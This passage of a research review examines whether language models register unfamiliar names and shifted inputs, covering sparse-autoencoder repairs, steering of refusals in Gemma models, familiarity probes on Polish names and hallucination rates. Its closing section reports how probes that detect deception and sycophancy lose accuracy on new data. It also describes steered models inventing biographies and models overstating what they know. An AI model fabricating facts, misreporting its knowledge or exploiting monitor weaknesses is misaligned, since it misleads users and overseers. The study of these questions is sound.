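Suresh and colleagues also tried to use the SAE to make Llama more robust. They tested this on Spoken-SQuAD, which contains passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD transcribed by a speech-recognition program. The transcripts have errors such as misspelt, split and substituted words. The original passages are the ID data.

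1. They recorded the SAE features at layer 19 for 5,000 transcripts and their originals.
2. They calculated the average feature strengths for the originals.
3. They trained small additions to Llama's earlier layers, called LoRA adapters, to move the features for the transcripts towards this average.
4. They tested the model on 5,351 other questions, counting only answers that matched the expected wording exactly.

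| Model | Original passages (ID) | Transcripts (OOD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.97 | 49.45 | 10.52 |
| After the repair | 67.88 | 58.33 | 9.55 |

The repair shrank the gap between clean text and transcripts by only about one point, because the repaired model improved almost as much on clean text as on transcripts. With 5,351 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a change that small could be due to chance. The paper describes the repair as nearly closing the gap because it compares the repaired model's 58.33% on transcripts with the original model's 59.97% on clean text.

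The repair is still useful, since it raised both scores by about 8 or 9 points, but it doesn't mainly correct the distribution shift. The adapters may have made Llama's answers shorter or closer to the expected wording, which would help under exact matching whether the passage was clean or misspelt. Training the same adapters on clean passages alone would test this. The researchers also applied the technique to adversarial prompts, where it made Llama refuse many more of them with little effect on its MMLU score.

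### Reading a signal from outside

As with other OOD scores, researchers compute this energy from outside the model, which may not itself use the difference being measured. Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious and potentially distracting, but some could equally help the model recover the intended word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons and attention heads that help with this recovery, some using nearby text and others the wider context. These neurons and heads also handle general features of grammar and word form, so they aren't dedicated misspelling detectors.

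An intervention by Zhu and colleagues supports this second interpretation. When they reduced the model's attention to tokens that looked like outliers, accuracy on GSM8K fell by as much as 31 points, so the damaged words were apparently still useful. Removing the extra features could also make performance worse if they are part of the same process.

Some models also mention misspellings in their reasoning. GPT-5-thinking-nano seemed to detect the errors in most of its reasoning on misspelt MMLU questions, but its accuracy still fell. Detecting a misspelling doesn't guarantee recovering the right word, and in a multiple-choice test a model can't ask what the user meant. To find out whether a model acts on an internal signal of unfamiliarity, researchers need to change that signal directly and see whether the model's answers change, as they have done with known and invented names.

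## Known and invented names: whether models register unfamiliarity and act on it

A language model can usually recall when the basketball player LeBron James was born. If asked the same question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, it has nothing to recall and will either decline or make up a date. Comparing names like these is a good test of whether a model registers unfamiliarity, because only the name changes and researchers can count how often the model declines.

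### Four meanings of "aware"

Someone who calls a model "aware" that a name is unfamiliar could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about familiarity | A classifier trained on labelled activations separates known from unknown names it has not seen before, and does so better than a classifier that uses only the spelling |
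| An outside score can read this information | The score works on new names, topics and question formats without labelled examples of each |
| The model's behaviour depends on it | Changing the information inside the model changes what the model does |
| The model reports it correctly | The model's answers to "do you know this?" match what it can recall |

Detection AUROC is evidence only about whether a model has information about a name's familiarity and whether a score can extract it. A score based on a perfect familiarity signal would have an AUROC of 1 even if none of the model's later layers used that signal.

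### From predicting knowledge to finding a feature

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of self-assessment. For P(True), a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the researchers trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer, without reference to any proposed answer. The models predicted P(IK) well and partly generalised to new tasks, but their estimates were poorly calibrated on those tasks, so a model's predictions about its own knowledge can also have an ID-OOD gap.

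Because P(IK) requires training, good predictions show that the information is available, but not that an ordinary model uses it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the information inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, described in the previous section, to find features that respond to one group and not the other:

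separation = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that do

For features that respond to known names, the subtraction is reversed. They wanted a general signal, so they scored each feature by its lowest separation across the four kinds of name and chose the one with the highest score. A feature with separations of 0.9 for players and 0.1 for songs would rank below one with 0.6 for both.

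The chosen feature for unknown names responds to "Wilson Brown", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It also responds to "Michael Joordan", which most people would recognise as a misspelling. In a further check on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, features for unknown names were active more often and features for known names less often. This is useful evidence because the songs have real titles rather than ones invented for a test.

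### Changing the feature changes the answer

To test whether behaviour depends on a feature, researchers can add its direction d to the model's internal representation x, which they call steering:

new x = x + α × d

The number α sets how strongly a direction is added. When Ferrando and colleagues added the direction for unknown names, the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, whereas before it had declined only some. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals slightly, and the model then made up details about Wilson Brown.

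These pushes were about twice as long as the representation itself, so they may have put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by editing the model's weights so that no layer could write along the direction for unknown names, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, because adding a signal shows only that the model can respond to it.

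The direction also affects recall. Some of the model's attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the direction for unknown names reduced the heads' attention even to known names.

The features came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model, so fine-tuning had probably reused an existing signal. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

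*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features affect each other in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported signs of "primitive 'metacognitive' circuits" that track the extent of the model's knowledge. According to a review of the paper, the model declines to answer by default, but features for known names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress the refusal.

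This would explain one kind of hallucination. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact requested. But the evidence comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Twelve models and 1,440 Polish names

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked whether familiarity comes in degrees. The dataset has 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly across deciles of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names that follow Polish word patterns and split into about as many tokens as the real ones.

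The twelve models come from four families. Bielik and PLLuM had extensive training on Polish text, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models. Brzezinka asked each model, in Polish, who or what each name was, and recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the answer began. A probe trained to separate the most-viewed 30% of real names from the invented ones then gave every name a familiarity score.

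The table shows the largest model in each family. The correlation is between the familiarity score and page views, among real names only.

| Model | AUROC, real against invented | Correlation with page views | Refusals, real names | Refusals, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.09 | 44% | 62% |
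| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.11 | 0% | 0% |

All four models carry information that separates real names from invented ones. Some of it is spelling, since a classifier that used only short strings of letters reached an AUROC of 0.786. The probes scored 0.07 to 0.15 higher.

In Bielik-11B, the score rises with popularity across the whole range. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, it separates real from invented names but hardly varies among the real ones. Training on Polish text probably explains the difference. Further training on Polish raised the correlation between score and popularity from 0.10 to 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, which started as Mistral-NeMo, and from 0.19 to 0.36 in a Llama model. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation was close to zero in all three Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

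The refusals are the clearest reason to distinguish between whether a model has information and whether it uses it. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never declined in 1,600 answers each, 400 of which were about invented names. Qwen3-14B answered every question even though it gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real names. Gemma-4 did decline, but familiarity alone doesn't explain its refusals. It declined 52–64% of questions about real people and 3% of those about real cities, which suggests that it is especially cautious about biographies.

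A model's familiarity with a name only moderately predicts whether its answer will be right. The probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.764 for Bielik-11B and 0.722 for PLLuM-12B. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed in meaning gave AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.782, but its advantage over the probe could be due to chance.

### Does the probe work in another language?

A probe might respond to the wording of the Polish question and not to the name. Brzezinka tested this on an earlier dataset of well-known, obscure and invented names, using four Bielik and two Gemma-4 models. The probe learned from questions in one language and then scored questions in the other, with the names unchanged. It kept 96–101% of its AUROC for separating well-known from invented names. (A figure above 100% means that it did slightly better in the new language.)

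However, the probe was trained on the same names, so it could have partly memorised them. With new names, the Bielik probes kept 98–100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74–93%.

Reporting AUROC as a percentage of its original value also understates the loss, because random guessing already gives 0.5. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.70 would keep 74% of its AUROC but lose more than half of its advantage over guessing.

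### Steering refusals in Gemma-4

Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four largest models that declined questions, so Brzezinka used it to test whether refusals depend on familiarity. The direction came from questions about 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes:

d = average activation for well-known names − average activation for obscure and invented names

After scaling d to a length of 1, Brzezinka added it to the activation h at layer 30:

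new h = h + α × rms(h) × d

Here rms(h) is the typical size of the 3,840 numbers in h, so the length of h is √3,840, or about 62, times rms(h). The push is therefore 13% of the length of h when α is 8, and 39% when α is −24. This is much gentler than the steering in Gemma 2, although Brzezinka applied it at every token, including those of the answer.

| Athletes | Refusal rate, no steering | Steered towards "unfamiliar" (α = −24) | Steered towards "familiar" (α = 8) |
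|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | – | 0.00 |
| Invented | 0.64 | – | 0.00 |

Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 0.24 to 1.00. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes combined from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead.

Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal, but this is a weak control because they garbled the text at the strengths where the familiarity direction worked best. A better control is a second direction that Brzezinka calculated from the difference between declined and answered questions about unfamiliar names. It was nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction and had no effect on refusals for well-known athletes, so the familiarity direction is not just a refusal direction.

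This is strong evidence that the familiarity direction affects refusals in Gemma-4-12B, but weaker evidence that the model's own familiarity signal normally controls them, because the steering continued while the model wrote its answer. The evidence without steering is mixed. A familiarity score based on how widely activity was spread across the model's neurons predicted refusals well for well-known athletes (AUROC 0.955) but barely for obscure or invented ones (about 0.6).

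The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of name. Nobody yet knows whether steering could make Bielik or Qwen3 decline.

### Does the model report what it knows?

A model can act on a signal without reporting it correctly. Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2, as a yes-or-no question, whether it was sure it knew each name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted these answers only slightly but had a large effect on refusals.

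Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the opposite mismatch when they steered Llama 3.1 8B with a direction for high-stakes situations. On ordinary conversations, the strongest steering shifted the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the stakes were high by 1.34 times the normal difference between low- and high-stakes conversations. But when the model wrote its own replies, and another model rated how seriously they treated the situation, the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. The judgements were about conversations, not the model's own knowledge, but the results show why a change in a model's reports can't be treated as a change in its behaviour.

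Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model says it knows an answer. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite when asked about a brown, fibrous coal, but claimed not to know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another, it admitted ignorance when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer to the "do you know" version. Further training made the answers consistent in both examples.

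### An external detector against stated confidence

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) compares a model's confidence with an outside detector. The system combines a vision-language model with a separate memory of concepts that users have taught the system. The detector measures how far a new concept is from everything in that memory. The model's behaviour depends on this distance because a programmer wrote a rule that, when the distance is large, instructs the model to call the concept new and ask for an explanation.

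In each of eight trials, Mouchon used 15 concepts taught to the system and 15 it had not been taught:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| External detector | 0.966 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.618 |
| Token-level confidence, from the probabilities of "yes, I know" and "no" | 0.292 |

The comparison favours the detector because "known" means stored in the memory the detector checks. The model may have learned about an untaught concept in its original training, in which case "yes, I know" is the right answer.

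An AUROC of 0.292 means that the model was usually more confident about the untaught concepts than the taught ones. Mouchon attributes this to the model claiming to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones, but equal confidence would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The low value could occur if some of the untaught concepts were famous places and some of the taught ones were invented terms, since the pool contained both. The result is a good reason to check a memory directly, but it doesn't show that models are generally unable to assess their own knowledge.

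### Unfamiliar statements and unstable answers

Unfamiliar names can also affect a model's answers about other things. Dies, Maynard and colleagues, in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026 revision), asked 21 models whether simple statements were true, false or neither, then asked again after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists were about well-known fiction, such as the location of the cartoon city Bikini Bottom. Others used invented words, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

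They measured the share of true statements that a model first accepted and then stopped accepting. For statements about cities, the median was 0.51 after one kind of invented list and 0.53 after the other. It was 0.27 after the fictional list, and 0.17 when that list included only statements that are true within their stories. The pattern was similar for word definitions, with medians of 0.49 and 0.67 after the invented lists and 0.34 and 0.29 after the fictional ones.

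Familiarity may be the cause, but a list of meaningless statements could also make a model more likely to answer "neither true nor false" to the next question. The model could follow that pattern without registering that the names were unfamiliar.

Dies and colleagues ran a parallel test on the models' activations. They retrained a probe with some invented or fictional statements labelled as true, and fewer than 8% of the judgements changed. The models never received the lists in this test, so the small change doesn't show that a model's internal representations stay stable while its answers change.

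### Guessing in deployed models

Users of commercial models can observe only behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it should decline:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026).

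The hallucination rate doesn't measure how often a model is right. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, while another answers 20 correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 76. Their rates are 60% and 5%, but the first model is far more useful for most purposes. Claude Fable 5.2, a real example, had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

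A low rate also doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, had a rate of only 8%, but it could have achieved this by declining nearly every difficult question. A fuller test would count how often a model declines questions it could have answered.

The rate can change much faster than knowledge does. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. This suggests that much of the difference between models comes from how their developers trained them to respond when unsure. (The 51% isn't directly comparable with the later 59%, because version 1.1 of the test removed questions that had become too easy.)

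### An unfamiliar name is not an unfamiliar distribution

Name familiarity differs from distribution shift because it depends on what a model can recall rather than on where the text came from. A question about Wilson Brown uses common words in a common form, so a perplexity filter would probably let it through even though the name is unfamiliar. A tweet about LeBron James might have the opposite problem, with a well-known name among odd spellings and hashtags.

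A model that can't recall anything about a person should say so or look them up, while an unfamiliar tweet may need no special treatment.

There is little reason to expect a feature for unknown names to detect unfamiliar text in general. Ferrando and colleagues excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text because they wanted features specific to names. They also warn that this form of self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts. Their experiments and Brzezinka's connect an internal state to behaviour, but do not test whether that state also responds to Shakespeare, clinical notes or a new kind of maths problem.

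### Probes have an ID-OOD gap too

The probes for wrong answers described earlier did worse on new datasets. Bajwa and Poesio measured the same effect for probes that detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). These probes don't measure familiarity, but a familiarity probe could also do worse on new datasets.

The table shows the probe with the best overall OOD result for each property. The last two columns give the percentage of true cases the probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of the others. A dash means there were too few examples to calculate this percentage.

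| Property | OOD test | AUROC, ID | AUROC, OOD | Gap | Caught, ID | Caught, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI Liar | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.026 | – | – |
| Deception | Roleplaying | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.294 | – | 7.8% |
| High stakes | real conversations | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.219 | 86.2% | 5.1% |
| Sycophancy | arithmetic | 0.976 | 0.879 | 0.097 | 86.2% | 20.0% |

The size of the performance gap depends on how closely the new data resembles the training data. Bajwa and Poesio trained the deception probe by giving the model the same true statement after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. AI Liar has a similar design, with identical answers in honest and deceptive contexts, and the probe did almost as well on it. In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers have different wording, and the same probe did much worse. Its AUROC on the two tests combined was 0.722, which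 mostly reflects its performance on Roleplaying because that test supplies 742 of the 796 examples.

For high-stakes conversations, AUROC understates the loss in performance. The probe's OOD AUROC was 0.774, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the share of high-stakes cases it caught fell from 86.2% to 5.1%. Even that result depends on resetting the threshold for the new data, which requires labelled examples from it.
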